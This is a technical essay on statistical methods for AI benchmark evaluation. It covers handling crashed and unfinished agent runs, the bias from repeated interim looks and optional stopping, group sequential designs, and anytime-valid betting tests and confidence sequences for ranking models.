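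The evaluator could take the durations from an earlier model's complete run, which assumes that the new model works at a similar speed. The evaluator could also weight results by task. If half of all earlier runs on a task finished within 40 minutes, each finished run on that task counts double. This assumes that successes and failures on the same task take equally long. The within-task comparison in *Beyond Resolution Rates* gives some reason to doubt this, although it compared different agents rather than repeated runs of one agent.

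Weighting can't correct for tasks that never finish in time, because they have no results to weight. When many runs are still pending, waiting longer is often a better use of computing time than starting more short runs and correcting their results.

### Crashes, retries and exhausted budgets

In the examples so far, every run eventually produces a result, but many agent runs never do. Buchanan and colleagues left about 27% of the Terminal-Bench trials they had collected out of their failure analysis because of infrastructure errors such as crashed environments and interrupted connections. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, lists 215 runs lost to failed model calls and 108 cancelled by infrastructure problems, alongside a main set of 768 scored runs. The problem was smaller in *SkillsBench* (2026), where only 78 of 9,396 trials had no scored result, 72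 of them because a command exceeded its time limit.

Dropping crashed runs can bias even the final score, because longer runs have more time in which to crash. Suppose server faults in the agent example occur on average once per 100 minutes of running time. About 9% of the successes and 33% of the failures would crash, which together make up 27% of all runs. The success rate among the remaining runs would be 31% instead of 25%, and waiting longer would not correct it. Faults that happen before the agent starts work don't cause this bias, because they are equally likely to affect long and short runs.

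Whether retrying solves the problem depends on what makes a run slow. If some tasks are always slow and always fail, retrying each one until it finishes brings the score back to 25%. But if the agent can either succeed quickly or fail slowly on the same task, each crash gives it another chance at a quick success, and the score stays at 31%. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* also warns that a bug in the agent may affect only certain inputs, which then get more attempts than others. It recommends checking whether retried items have significantly different results from the rest.

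Resuming an interrupted run from a saved point avoids giving the agent a new attempt. *Accelerate Bench* fills some of its gaps this way and others with new runs. When an agent has more than three eligible runs on a task, the paper keeps the three most recent, regardless of score. This stops anyone from picking the best results, but a run is eligible only if it survives, which can depend on its length.

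Agents cause some crashes themselves. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench with different limits on memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs under strict limits and 2.1% when agents had three times the specified resources. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Excluding such runs would inflate the agent's score. If 5.8% of runs were dropped and all of them were failures, a score of 40% would become 42.5%. Removing the limits altogether cut errors by another 1.6 points, but it also made the test easier by letting agents use methods that needed more memory, and the success rate rose by almost 4 points.

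*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for managing computer systems, retries an attempt without scoring it only if it fails during setup, before the agent can act. After that, every attempt counts, including timeouts and cases where the agent disables its own network connection. If the environment is too damaged for the scorer to run, the attempt gets zero. Without these rules, an agent could get a second attempt by breaking its environment.

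Benchmarks differ more in how they treat faults the agent didn't cause. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes them from its averages, though it counts timeouts as failures. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, counts both crashes and timeouts as failures and describes this as conservative. That is true if the concern is overrating a product, but in a test for dangerous capabilities the cautious choice is the opposite, because scoring a crash as a failure makes the model look safer than the evidence supports.

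How unfinished runs are scored makes a large difference when there are many of them. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes to complete scientific tasks. Between 62% and 95% of runs finished, depending on the task, and for 42% of the configurations only some repeats finished. On the task with the lowest completion rate, predicting how RNA molecules fold, finished runs had a mean score of 0.63. Counting unfinished runs as zero would lower the mean to 0.39, and counting them as perfect would raise it to 0.77.

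With the small and medium-sized models in that study, extra time raised the number of finished runs but lowered their average score. The additional runs may have been weaker, which would lower the average by itself. But Wiedmann and colleagues found that the drop mostly held even among configurations that finished under every time limit. They suggest that extra time may let an agent continue with a poor approach until it submits something.

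Software settings can hide these decisions from the reader. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example with four items: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one error, and one answer whose grade Inspect could not read from the grading model's output. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2 because it counts only the first two. If the error happened while the agent was working, and the evaluator has set Inspect to score such items, the accuracy can become 1/3. Across all four items, accuracy would be 1/4 if the last two were both counted as wrong and 3/4 if both were counted as correct.

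Inspect can also mark a run as successful when some items have no result. According to UK AISI's instructions for recovering a crashed evaluation, the user can choose to record an item as an error if it keeps hanging, so that the software doesn't retry it forever. If every other item is complete, the log then gets the status "success", though the items with no score may be the slowest ones.

In other cases, a missing result is recorded as if it were a real one. *MANGO Arena* (2026) put language models in charge of companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of 288 calls to one model, DeepSeek, failed, and the simulation treated each failure as a decision to order nothing, which made the model's ordering look more erratic than it was. After the researchers changed the settings, seven calls still failed because the model used its whole output allowance on hidden reasoning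 before answering. The paper recommends separately reporting how often an agent fails to reach a decision.

Readers can judge any of these choices if the evaluator publishes the number of runs planned, started, finished and scored. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, reports that 2,062 of the 2,073 planned runs in its additional experiments have scores. The other 11 could change a success rate over all the planned runs by at most about half a percentage point.

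## Repeated looks and stopping at a good moment

Even if the evaluator shuffles the queue and waits for every slow run, an evaluation can still go wrong when someone watches the results and uses them to decide when to stop. In the rest of this section, items arrive in random order and no results are missing, so any error comes from checking the results repeatedly and choosing when to stop.

### A 5% test at every look

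Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator tests the difference between their scores. The evaluator usually divides the difference by its standard error to get a z-score and, at the 5% significance level, declares a winner if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If the evaluator tests only once, at a point planned in advance, they name a false winner in 5% of evaluations.

Now the evaluator tests halfway through, stops if there is a winner, and otherwise tests again at the end. Each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm. In about 1.7% of evaluations, both looks would give a false alarm, so the chance of at least one is 5 + 5 − 1.7 = 8.3%. The false alarms overlap because the second test reuses the data from the first. The z-scores after n₁ and n₂ items have a correlation of √(n₁/n₂), here about 0.71. The chance of a false alarm is higher when the looks share little data. The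 University of Washington's *Lecture 4* (2023), course notes on clinical trials, gives the example of one look after 10 observations and another after 10,000. The error rate is then close to 9.75%, the figure for two independent tests.

In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe worked out the error rate for longer series of equally spaced looks. The table's figures for up to 20 looks come from the University of Washington notes, which credit Armitage and colleagues, and the rest come from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978).

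| Looks, each with a 5% test | Chance of at least one false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 14.2% |
| 10 | 19.3% |
| 20 | 24.8% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited data and unlimited looks, the chance of a false positive reaches 100%, because the z-score comparing two tied models keeps fluctuating and eventually passes any fixed threshold. Its record high grows extremely slowly, though, so an evaluator who looks a thousand times still has a nearly even chance of avoiding a false positive.

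Leaderboards add more comparisons at each look. In the simulation by Khosravi and Huo mentioned earlier, the six tied models had a true accuracy of about 60% and answered 2,000 items. At each look, the program tested all 30 claims of the form "A is better than B", with a standard correction for making 30 comparisons at once. With a single planned look, 3.3% of runs contained a false claim under McNemar's exact test, which considers only the items where two models' scores differ and checks whether the split is more uneven than a fair coin would plausibly produce. The figure was 3.6% with an ordinary z-test. With 200 looks, the rates were 30% and 51%, because the correction accounted for the 30 comparisons at each look but not for the number of looks.

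The z-test probably does worse because the first looks include so few items. Suppose that after 10 items, two models have differed on five, and A was right on all five. If the models are equal, the probability of this under an exact test is 1 in 32. The z-score is 3, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 740 under the normal curve, low enough to pass the corrected threshold. This problem doesn't show up in a single look after 2,000 items.

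Six-way ties are also the worst case. When only two pairs of models were tied, the error rates at 200 looks fell to 9.7% and 18%. With no exact ties but some gaps of 0.4 percentage points, they were 4.6% and 11.7%. On real data for the twenty highest-scoring models of a public leaderboard, repeated looks produced a false claim in at most 2 of 50 random orders per benchmark, excluding one test that didn't suit the scoring. Most of those models really did differ, which makes false claims less likely.

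*Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* cites simulations in which researchers tested after 10 observations and then after each of four further batches of 10, with an error rate of up to 14.3%. In defence of peeking, it points out that the additional looks also raise the chance of detecting a real difference. An evaluator can get this benefit without the additional errors by using a stricter threshold at each look.

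### A flattering score without any test

As the four-item benchmark showed, stopping can inflate a score even if nobody runs a test. To see how much, take a model that answers half of all items correctly. The evaluator gives it one item and stops if the answer is right, and otherwise gives it a second item and stops there. Half of these runs report 100%. A quarter go wrong then right and report 50%, and the last quarter report 0%. The expected score is

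½ × 100% + ¼ × 50% + ¼ × 0% = 62.5%.

Taking one item every time, or two items every time, would give 50%.

The model answers no better than before. A run yields 0.75 correct answers on average and uses 1.5 items on average, so an evaluator who pooled the answers from many such runs would find that about half were correct. The inflation comes from giving each run equal weight, because a run that stops after a correct first answer then counts as much as one that continues to a second item after a wrong first answer.

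An evaluator willing to wait longer for a good moment to stop can inflate the score further. *Estimating π with a Coin* (Propp, 2026) considers someone who tosses a fair coin until heads first outnumber tails, then records the proportion of heads. Half the runs end after one toss with a score of 100%, an eighth end after three tosses with 2/3, and a sixteenth end after five with 3/5. Over all possible run lengths, the average score is π/4, or about 78.5%. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, stopping as soon as right answers outnumber wrong ones therefore inflates the average score by 28.5 points.

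The effect is smaller for a better model, because its score has less room to rise. *Estimating Many Constants With a Coin* (Ekhad and Zeilberger, 2026) extends the calculation to biased coins, and its formula gives a score of about 91% for a model whose true rate is 75%.

An evaluator who can stop at any moment and wants the highest expected success rate should accept a modest one quite early. In *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, Häggström and Wästlund (2012) study a player who tosses a fair coin and tries to maximise the expected proportion of heads. They prove that with five heads and three tails the player should stop and take 62.5%, even though the game has no time limit. More tosses tend to pull the proportion back towards a half.

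### Early stops and late stops

The inflation shrinks as the evaluator waits for a larger lead. Propp reports that if the coin-tosser requires a lead of two heads instead of one, the expected proportion of heads is ln 2, or 69.3%. A lead of ten gives about 55%, and for larger leads the excess over 50% is roughly one divided by twice the lead. Larger leads take more tosses, and a proportion based on many tosses is unlikely to be far from the true rate.

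Evaluations usually have a maximum length, so consider a plan for 1,000 items with one look along the way. The model's true success rate is 50%, each item is an independent draw, and the evaluator stops at the look if the score is above 50%. The average errors, in percentage points, are:

| Look after | Runs that stop | Runs that continue to 1,000 | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | +4.3 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
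| 500 items | +1.8 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| 900 items | +1.4 | −1.2 | +0.1 |

The last column uses the same identity as the sorted queue, where the error of a partial score is the unseen fraction times the gap between seen and unseen items. In a shuffled run, the unseen items would have averaged 50% whether or not the evaluator stopped. The inflation over all runs is therefore the chance of stopping times the unseen fraction times the average excess over 50% in the runs that stop. After 100 items, this is 0.46 × 0.9 × 4.3, or 1.8 points.

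The runs that continue have the opposite error, because they are the ones that started badly. If an evaluator could have stopped early but went on to run all 1,000 items, the full score will therefore be slightly too low on average.

A stricter stopping rule reduces the average error over all runs but increases it among the runs that stop. If the evaluator looks after 500 items and stops only when the score is at least two standard errors above 50%, about 2% of runs stop. The average error over all runs drops below 0.1 points, but among the runs that stop, scores are on average more than 5 points too high.

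Clinical statisticians have studied both averages for decades. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs I* (2021) defines conditional bias as the expected estimate among trials that stop at a given stage, minus the true effect. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* reports the same pattern as the example above: bias is usually small across all trials but can be substantial among those that stop early for success. *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) shows that conditional bias is larger in small trials, and that trials that don't stop early when they could underestimate the effect.

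A reader usually sees one report from a run that has already stopped, so the conditional figure is more relevant. But early stopping explains only part of the overestimate, because selecting successes for attention inflates estimates even without interim looks. *Communicating results in trials with multiple hypotheses or adaptive design features* (2026) cites work by Freidlin and Korn, who found that the overestimate in trials stopped early is usually not much larger than in comparable fixed-size trials with positive results.

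Statisticians can adjust the estimate, but correcting for conditional bias may produce an estimate of no benefit even when the trial stopped because the treatment appeared to work. AI evaluators often have an easier remedy because the remaining items are still available to run. They can make the decision at the early look, finish the run anyway, and publish the full score. This saves no computing time, but it removes the inflation if they do it for every run.

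The direction of the bias depends on what the evaluator hopes to see. A team that stops a test for dangerous behaviour as soon as the rate looks reassuringly low will report a rate that is too low.

### Planning the looks in advance

Pocock and colleagues surveyed the organisers of 40 cancer trials in the 1970s. Of these, 33 had looked at interim results, but 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. Organisers can't simply avoid looking, because a trial must stop if one treatment is clearly better. Statisticians therefore developed group sequential designs, in which the organisers fix the number of looks in advance and use a stricter threshold at each than they would for a single look, so that the total chance of a false alarm is 5%.

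Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. For five looks, the z-score must pass 2.413 each time, which corresponds to a significance level of 1.58% per look. O'Brien and Fleming proposed a threshold that starts very high and falls as the data accumulate. The table applies both designs to a comparison of two models on 1,000 items, with a look after every 200. It assumes that, on 20% of the items, exactly one of the two models is right.

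| Items scored | Pocock threshold (z) | Lead needed (correct answers) | O'Brien-Fleming threshold (z) | Lead needed (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.413 | 16 | 4.562 | 29 |
| 400 | 2.413 | 22 | 3.226 | 29 |
| 600 | 2.413 | 27 | 2.634 | 29 |
| 800 | 2.413 | 31 | 2.281 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 2.413 | 35 | 2.040 | 29 |

The O'Brien-Fleming z-score thresholds amount to stopping when one model is 29 answers ahead. A single test at the end would require a lead of 28, so the four additional looks raise the lead required at the end by one answer, compared with seven under Pocock's design.

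Pocock's design accepts this drawback to stop sooner when the difference is large. Pocock compared it with a fixed-size trial that had a 90% chance of detecting a given difference. With five looks, the largest possible trial was about 20% bigger than the fixed one, but when the difference was real, the average trial was about 31% smaller. Most of the reduction came from the first interim look, and going from five looks to ten reduced the average size by less than 3%.

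O'Brien-Fleming thresholds look like the better default for most evaluations. In a worked example in the University of Washington notes, a trial without interim looks needs 165 patients per group. With four looks, it needs 168 using O'Brien-Fleming-type thresholds and 195 using Pocock-type thresholds. According to the notes, Pocock himself recommends against his procedure.

The choice of design can decide the result, as one of Pocock's examples shows. In a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, the fifth and last analysis gave a z-score of about 2.06. That would have been significant in a trial with one planned test, but it fell short of Pocock's threshold of 2.413, and he called the result "interesting but inconclusive". It would have just passed the O'Brien-Fleming threshold of 2.040. An evaluator who picks the design after seeing the z-score therefore loses the protection against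 false positives that either design would have given.

### Spending an error budget

Fixed designs require equally spaced looks, which is awkward if a computing cluster returns 290 results by Tuesday morning and 550 by Wednesday. Lan and DeMets removed this requirement in 1983 with a method that divides the 5% chance of a false alarm among the looks. Before the run, the evaluator chooses a function that sets how much of the 5% may be used by the time a fraction t of the data is in. At each look, a program finds the threshold that brings the total chance of a false alarm so far up to the permitted amount.

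The most popular function for a one-sided error of 2.5% is

α*(t) = 2[1 − Φ(2.2414/√t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. At t = 1 it equals 2.5%, so the final look uses whatever remains. The University of Washington notes work through looks at 29%, 55% and 100% of the data, which would be 290, 550 and 1,000 items here. The thresholds are 4.00, 2.81 and 1.97. By the second look, the evaluator has used only a tenth of the budget.

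This function gives thresholds close to those of O'Brien and Fleming. It uses 6% of the budget by the halfway point, compared with 62% for a function that mimics Pocock's thresholds.

Under the Lan-DeMets method, the evaluator doesn't need to decide the number of looks in advance, but their timing must not depend on the results. A team can look on Wednesday because it meets on Wednesdays. If A narrowly misses the threshold after 550 items and someone schedules another look at 570 in the hope that A will cross it, the calculation no longer holds.

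### Stopping because a win is unlikely

A planned look can also end a run that has little chance of success, which trial statisticians call stopping for futility. Suppose A and B are level after 600 of the 1,000 items. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, A now has to beat B by 29 answers on the remaining 400. Even if A is truly better by 3 percentage points, its expected lead on those items is 12 answers with a standard deviation of about 9, so it has roughly a 3% chance of reaching 29. The team could reasonably use the computing time for something else.

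Giving up on a poor run can cause the team to miss a real improvement, but it cannot create a false claim that A is better. However, if the designers lower the success thresholds on the assumption that poor runs will always stop, an evaluator who continues one will have a higher rate of false claims than planned. Statistical software such as Stata therefore offers "nonbinding" futility boundaries, which keep the success thresholds strict enough that the evaluator can continue a run after it crosses the futility boundary without exceeding the planned error rate.

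Scores from runs abandoned for looking bad are too low on average, just as scores from runs stopped for looking good are too high. If a team drops weak checkpoints early, their last scores will therefore tend to overstate how weak they were.

### Savings on a vision-language leaderboard

Arviv and colleagues applied a group sequential design to AI evaluation. They used stored results for 206 models on the Open VLM Leaderboard to simulate evaluations that began with 600 items and added 100 at a time. After each batch, they calculated thresholds and confidence intervals using a standard clinical-trials package with a Pocock spending function. Running all 14,400 items would involve well over a hundred looks.

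When the evaluator accepted a 95% interval of plus or minus 2.5 points, the average run could stop after about 20% of the items. A second rule stopped the run when further items hardly narrowed the interval. It used 44% fewer items than the full run, and the interval was only 0.132 points less precise.

Both rules stop the evaluation based on precision rather than a good result, so they largely avoid the inflation described above. For right-or-wrong scores, precision still depends weakly on the score, because the estimated variance is smaller further from 50%. A model with a true rate of 80% that starts out at 85% appears to need about 20% fewer items for the same precision, so its evaluation tends to stop a little sooner. With hundreds of items, the resulting bias should be very small.

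Comparisons between models saved fewer items when the models' scores were close. Among 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models, pairs more than 2 points apart usually needed at most 40% of the items, while pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed all of them. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on more efficient evaluation, draws the same conclusion about sequential methods in general.

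The sequential design separated 76% of the pairs with 95% confidence, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 items. The sequential runs could use up to 14,400 items, so the comparison is not like for like, but their advantage is that they used the extra items only on the hard pairs. In another test, a rule that dropped any model scoring below 60 points eliminated 86 of the 206 models early and cut the total amount of evaluation from 50% of a full evaluation to 30%.

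These figures measure cost. For the error rate, the evaluator relies on the mathematics of the design, and that depends on its assumptions.

### Whether a user can stop for any reason

Arviv and colleagues assume that the observations are independent, the test statistic is approximately normal, and the number of looks is fixed in advance. They also say that users can, in principle, stop whenever they like without losing the guarantees.

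Stopping before the last planned look does not raise the chance of declaring a false winner. The thresholds limit the chance that a tied pair crosses one at any planned look, so stopping after the third look because the budget ran out or the team lost interest only removes later chances to cross. The evaluator may claim a winner if the z-score has passed the threshold, and otherwise must report the comparison as undecided. The adjusted confidence intervals work the same way because they allow for every planned look at once.

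The remark is wrong if it also covers unplanned looks and unplanned extensions. Suppose a team plans five looks with Pocock's threshold of 2.413 and finishes with a z-score of 2.2. It then decides to double its data, with five more looks at the same threshold. A team that always does this when it finds no winner has a false-alarm rate of about 7% instead of 5%. Watching a live dashboard between batches is worse, because each refresh counts as a look if someone would stop because of it. Anytime-valid methods don't need a schedule, and some Bayesians argue that the number of looks shouldn't matter at all.

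Treating related items as independent can do more damage than a few extra looks. If items come in related groups, as in the reading test DROP, the naive standard error may be a third of the correct one when the results are meant to generalize to a wider population of tasks. A threshold of 2.413 naive standard errors is then only about 0.8 correct standard errors, and the difference between two equally good models exceeds that 42% of the time at a single look.

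For a fixed benchmark in random order, the dependence between results is harmless except that it makes the z-test too cautious. The test doesn't account for the items running out, so it overstates the uncertainty when few remain. Khosravi and Huo measured this effect by using a Pocock design with ten looks to find the top three of twenty models on a simulated 5,000-item benchmark. The design settled every model's status in 56% of runs, compared with 99% for their anytime-valid method, which used about the same resources.

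It also produced a false claim in 2.7% of runs. That is below 5%, but the design did not correct for comparing many pairs, and the rate could be much higher with more near-ties. With a correction for all 380 ordered pairs, the design settled the question in only 3% of runs. Arviv and colleagues also leave out this correction for simplicity. Among 100 pairs of equally good models, their method would produce up to five false winners on average, even if every assumption held.

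The thresholds also don't correct the score itself. If a team stops at a planned look because A has just crossed the threshold, it has good evidence that A is better, but the lead it reports will be too large on average.

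## Tests and intervals that hold at every look

Group sequential designs need a schedule of looks, but people check a live dashboard at unplanned times, such as after 137 items. Anytime-valid methods keep the chance of a false claim at or below 5% however often people look. For now, we assume that the results arrive in random order.

### A gambler who bets on model A

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A is better than model B. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and, before each item, stakes a fraction λ of it on A outscoring B. If Z is A's score minus B's score on the item, the gambler's wealth changes by a factor of

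1 + λZ.

With a stake of one half, wealth grows by 50% when only A is right, halves when only B is right, and stays the same when both models get the same score.

The gambler bets against the null hypothesis that A is no better than B. If the null hypothesis is true and the items are independent draws from a population, Z averages zero or less, so the expected factor is at most 1. The gambler may change the stake from item to item but must choose it before seeing the result. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes each bet as a ticket that costs 1 unit and has an expected payoff of at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The gambler's wealth in such a game is an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1 no matter when one stops.

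A gambler who can't expect to make money will rarely get rich. If they start with 1 unit of money, can't go into debt, and quit as soon as they have 20, their expected final wealth is at least 20p, where p is the probability that they ever reach 20. Their expected final wealth also can't be more than 1, so p is at most 5%. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, generalizes this result. Under the null hypothesis, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

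The evaluator can therefore declare A better when the gambler's wealth reaches 20, even if they check it after every item. If the models are tied, the chance of wrongly declaring a winner is at most 5% even with 1,000 looks, compared with 53% for an ordinary 5% test at each look.

Later losses don't cancel the result. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) explains that the evaluator can use 1 divided by the gambler's highest wealth so far as a p-value, which measures how surprising the data would be under the null hypothesis. If the gambler's wealth peaks at 25 and then falls to 3, the p-value is still 1/25, or 4%, but the gambler has only 3 units left to bet on further items.

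An evaluation that is still undecided at its planned end can also continue without raising the error rate, which a run under Pocock's design cannot do. The gambler keeps betting with whatever money remains.

### How much to stake

Any stake from 0 to 1 keeps the error guarantee, but a bad choice can stop the gambler from ever detecting a real difference. Suppose only A is right on 12% of items and only B is right on 8%, so A is 4 points better. With a stake of one half, a win followed by a loss leaves the gambler with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of their money. A doesn't win often enough to make up for this, so the gambler's wealth tends to zero.

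With a stake of one fifth, the average change in the logarithm of wealth per item is

0.12 × ln 1.2 + 0.08 × ln 0.8 = 0.0040.

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, reaching 20 takes roughly 740 items. In this kind of game, growth is fastest when the stake equals the gap between the models divided by the share of items on which they differ, here 0.04/0.20 = 0.2.

Because the evaluator doesn't know the gap in advance, Khosravi and Huo divide the starting money equally among five gamblers, who stake 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 50%, and use their average wealth. This average is never less than a fifth of the best gambler's wealth. In a simulation with six models whose accuracies ran from 50% to 60%, a fixed stake of 25% established 7 of the 15 true pairwise orderings after 20,000 items, while the average established 14. Even the average can miss a difference that is very small compared with the share of items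 on which the models differ.

### Turning bets into an interval

The same idea gives an interval for one model's score. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) set up a separate betting game for every possible mean m. Each game is fair if the true mean is m. The interval contains every m for which the gambler's wealth has not yet reached 1/α.

An interval excludes the true mean only if the gambler's wealth in that one fair game ever reaches 20, which has a probability of at most 5%. So with a probability of at least 95%, every interval from the first item to the last contains the true mean. Intervals with this property are called a confidence sequence.

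For example, suppose a model answers its first 12 items correctly. In the game for each m, the gambler spreads their money evenly over all possible success rates p. A correct answer multiplies the money on p by p/m, and a wrong answer multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − m). After 12 correct answers, the gambler's total wealth is

1 / (13 × m¹²).

For m = 0.5 this is 315, so the evaluator can rule out a 50% success rate. For m = 0.7 it is 5.6, so 70% remains possible. The cut-off is about 63%, so the interval runs from 63% to 100%. A single look planned at 12 items would have given about 74% to 100%.

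Stopping when the score happens to be high still inflates it, as in the coin-tossing examples. The interval is wide enough to allow for this, so the evaluator should report the interval alongside the score.

### Changing the odds as a benchmark runs out

On a fixed benchmark, each result changes what the evaluator should expect from the remaining items. If two models are tied overall and A leads after the first 100 items, B must do better on the rest. The gambler can account for this by changing the odds.

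Suppose the benchmark has N items in random order, and S is A's lead in points after t − 1 items. Under the null hypothesis, the differences on all N items add up to zero or less. The differences on the N − t + 1 unseen items must therefore add up to −S or less. The next item is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected difference is at most

b = −S / (N − t + 1).

The gambler bets on whether Z will exceed b instead of zero, and the item changes their wealth by a factor of

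1 + λ(Z − b)/(1 + b).

Dividing by 1 + b limits the gambler's loss to the stake, because (Z − b)/(1 + b) is −1 when only B is right. Khosravi and Huo also keep b between −0.99 and 1 to avoid dividing by zero.

In this example, models A and B tie on a ten-item benchmark. Only A is right on three items, only B is right on another three, and they get the same score on the other four. The gambler stakes one half each time, and the first four results are as follows.

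| Item | Result | A's lead before the item | b | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only A right | 0 | 0 | 1.500 | 1.50 |
| 2 | Same score | 1 | −1/9 | 1.063 | 1.59 |
| 3 | Only A right | 1 | −1/8 | 1.643 | 2.62 |
| 4 | Only B right | 2 | −2/7 | 0.500 | 1.31 |

The gambler makes a small profit on the second item even though neither model wins it. A was already ahead by one, so B would have to gain ground on the remaining items for the models to tie overall, and it gained none on this one.

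It's easy to check that the second bet is fair. Nine items remain: two that only A gets right, four with equal scores, and three that only B gets right. The factors are 1.625, 1.0625 and 0.5, so the average is

(2 × 1.625 + 4 × 1.0625 + 3 × 0.5) / 9 = 1.

This calculation gives all nine items the same chance of coming next. The method needs that to be true at every step, so its guarantee requires a random order.

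### What the guarantee costs

An interval that holds at every look must be wider than one for a single planned look. The table compares half-widths for a model that gets half its items right, with items drawn from an unlimited population. The first column of results is for the ordinary 95% interval. The second comes from spreading the gambler's money over all success rates, as in the 12-item example. The third comes from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's formula for a sequence tuned to be narrowest at a chosen number of items, here 1,000.

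| Items scored | One planned look (points) | Every look, money spread evenly (points) | Every look, tuned for 1,000 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±15.5 | ±23.6 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±5.6 | ±4.3 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±1.9 | ±2.4 |

After 1,000 items, the evenly spread version is 1.8 times as wide as the ordinary interval. It would need about 3,600 items to narrow to ±3.1 points. An evaluator who expects to decide at around 1,000 items can reduce the extra width to about 40% by tuning the sequence, but this makes the early intervals much wider.

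This trade-off makes it hard to say which confidence sequence is best. In *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means*, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) point out that for any typical sequence there is another that is narrower at some sample sizes and wider at others. They compare sequences by the average number of observations each needs to reach a given width. By this measure, the betting method comes within a factor of two of the best possible width, apart from a logarithmic term.

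The formula behind the last column doesn't adapt to how much the scores vary. It gives the same width for a model that gets 95% of its items right as for one that gets 50%, although the first model's scores vary less. Betting methods that adjust their stakes to the data can give narrower intervals when the variance is low.

The intervals narrow further on a fixed benchmark, because each scored item leaves fewer unknown. Halfway through a 1,000-item benchmark, the tuned interval is 28% narrower than it would be for an unlimited population.

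### Ranking 395 models

A leaderboard of 20 models involves 380 claims of the form "A is better than B", each tested by a separate gambler who bets on it. If gamblers only had to reach 20 times their starting money to establish a claim, false claims would be common among closely matched models.

Khosravi and Huo solve this by testing whole rankings. Three models have 13 possible rankings if ties count, and eight models have 545,835. If a ranking is correct, every gambler betting on a claim it contradicts is playing a fair or unfavorable game, so these gamblers' average wealth also has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method permanently removes a ranking when this average reaches 20, and reports only the claims that are true in every remaining ranking. Averaging is valid even though all the gamblers bet on the same items, whereas multiplying their wealth would generally require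 independent bets.

With more than about eight models, listing every ranking becomes impractical. A shortcut is to multiply the threshold by the number of ordered pairs, which raises it from 20 to about 3.1 million for 395 models. Because wealth compounds, a gambler whose wealth grows at a steady rate needs only about five times as many items to reach 3.1 million as to reach 20.

In the simulation of six equally good models with 200 looks, the method made a false claim in 1.6% of runs, compared with 30% and 51% for the two fixed-sample methods. Its false-claim rate also stayed below 5% when the models' errors were strongly correlated. In another simulation, with four tied models and an allowed error rate of 20%, it rejected the true ranking in 18.4% of runs, so its error rate can come close to the allowed limit.

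Khosravi and Huo then used stored results for 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each of six benchmarks, they put the items in 50 random orders, checked the results after every 1% of the items, and compared each claim with the full scores.

| Benchmark | Items | Correct orderings established halfway, top 20 models | Correct orderings established halfway, all 395 models | Share of full evaluation used to settle the top three, all 395 models |
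|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 50% | 86% | 6.2% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 49% | 77% | 15.2% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 22% | 78% | 16.7% |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2% | 26% | 47.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 0% | 48% | 36.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 17% | 55% | 27.3% |

None of the runs with all 395 models produced a false claim, and one of the 900 runs with smaller groups did. Exact ties were again rare in these data, which helps keep the error rate low.

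The first half of a small benchmark is unlikely to show how closely matched models rank. On ARC-Challenge, the method established none of the orderings among the top twenty models after half the items. It did much better on MMLU, which has 12 times as many items.

The last column of the table counts a model's items only until the method has determined whether that model is in the top three. On MMLU, this took 6.2% of the full evaluation because most models were far from third place and dropped out almost at once. When only the top twenty models were tested, it took 31%. Testing all the models still used more computing, equivalent to about 24 complete model runs instead of six. On the four smaller benchmarks, the method usually left a few models near the boundary undecided.

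The rule for dropping models from the test strongly affects how much of the evaluation has to be run. In a simulation with 20 models, dropping each one when its own position was settled used 22% of a full evaluation, compared with 84% when every model stayed in until all 20 positions were settled.

Khosravi and Huo's method is at a disadvantage to fixed-sample methods if people look only once, early in the run. After a quarter of the items, the best fixed-sample methods established up to 8 percentage points more of the orderings among the top twenty models. By halfway, Khosravi and Huo's method matched or beat the strongest of them on five of the six benchmarks. Its lead at the end of a benchmark is less meaningful, because the fixed-sample methods don't account for the items running out.

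The evaluator must choose the models before the run begins, and each model must have a score on every item until it drops out. Results that are missing because an agent is still working therefore need special handling.

### Human votes and robot trials

Some leaderboards rank models by votes instead of benchmark scores. For each vote, a person picks the better of two models' answers to the same prompt. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* introduces SERPANT, which runs a betting test for each pair of models and limits the chance of making even one false claim across all pairs. It uses earlier votes to choose the next pair in a tournament, so it can collect more votes on closely matched models.

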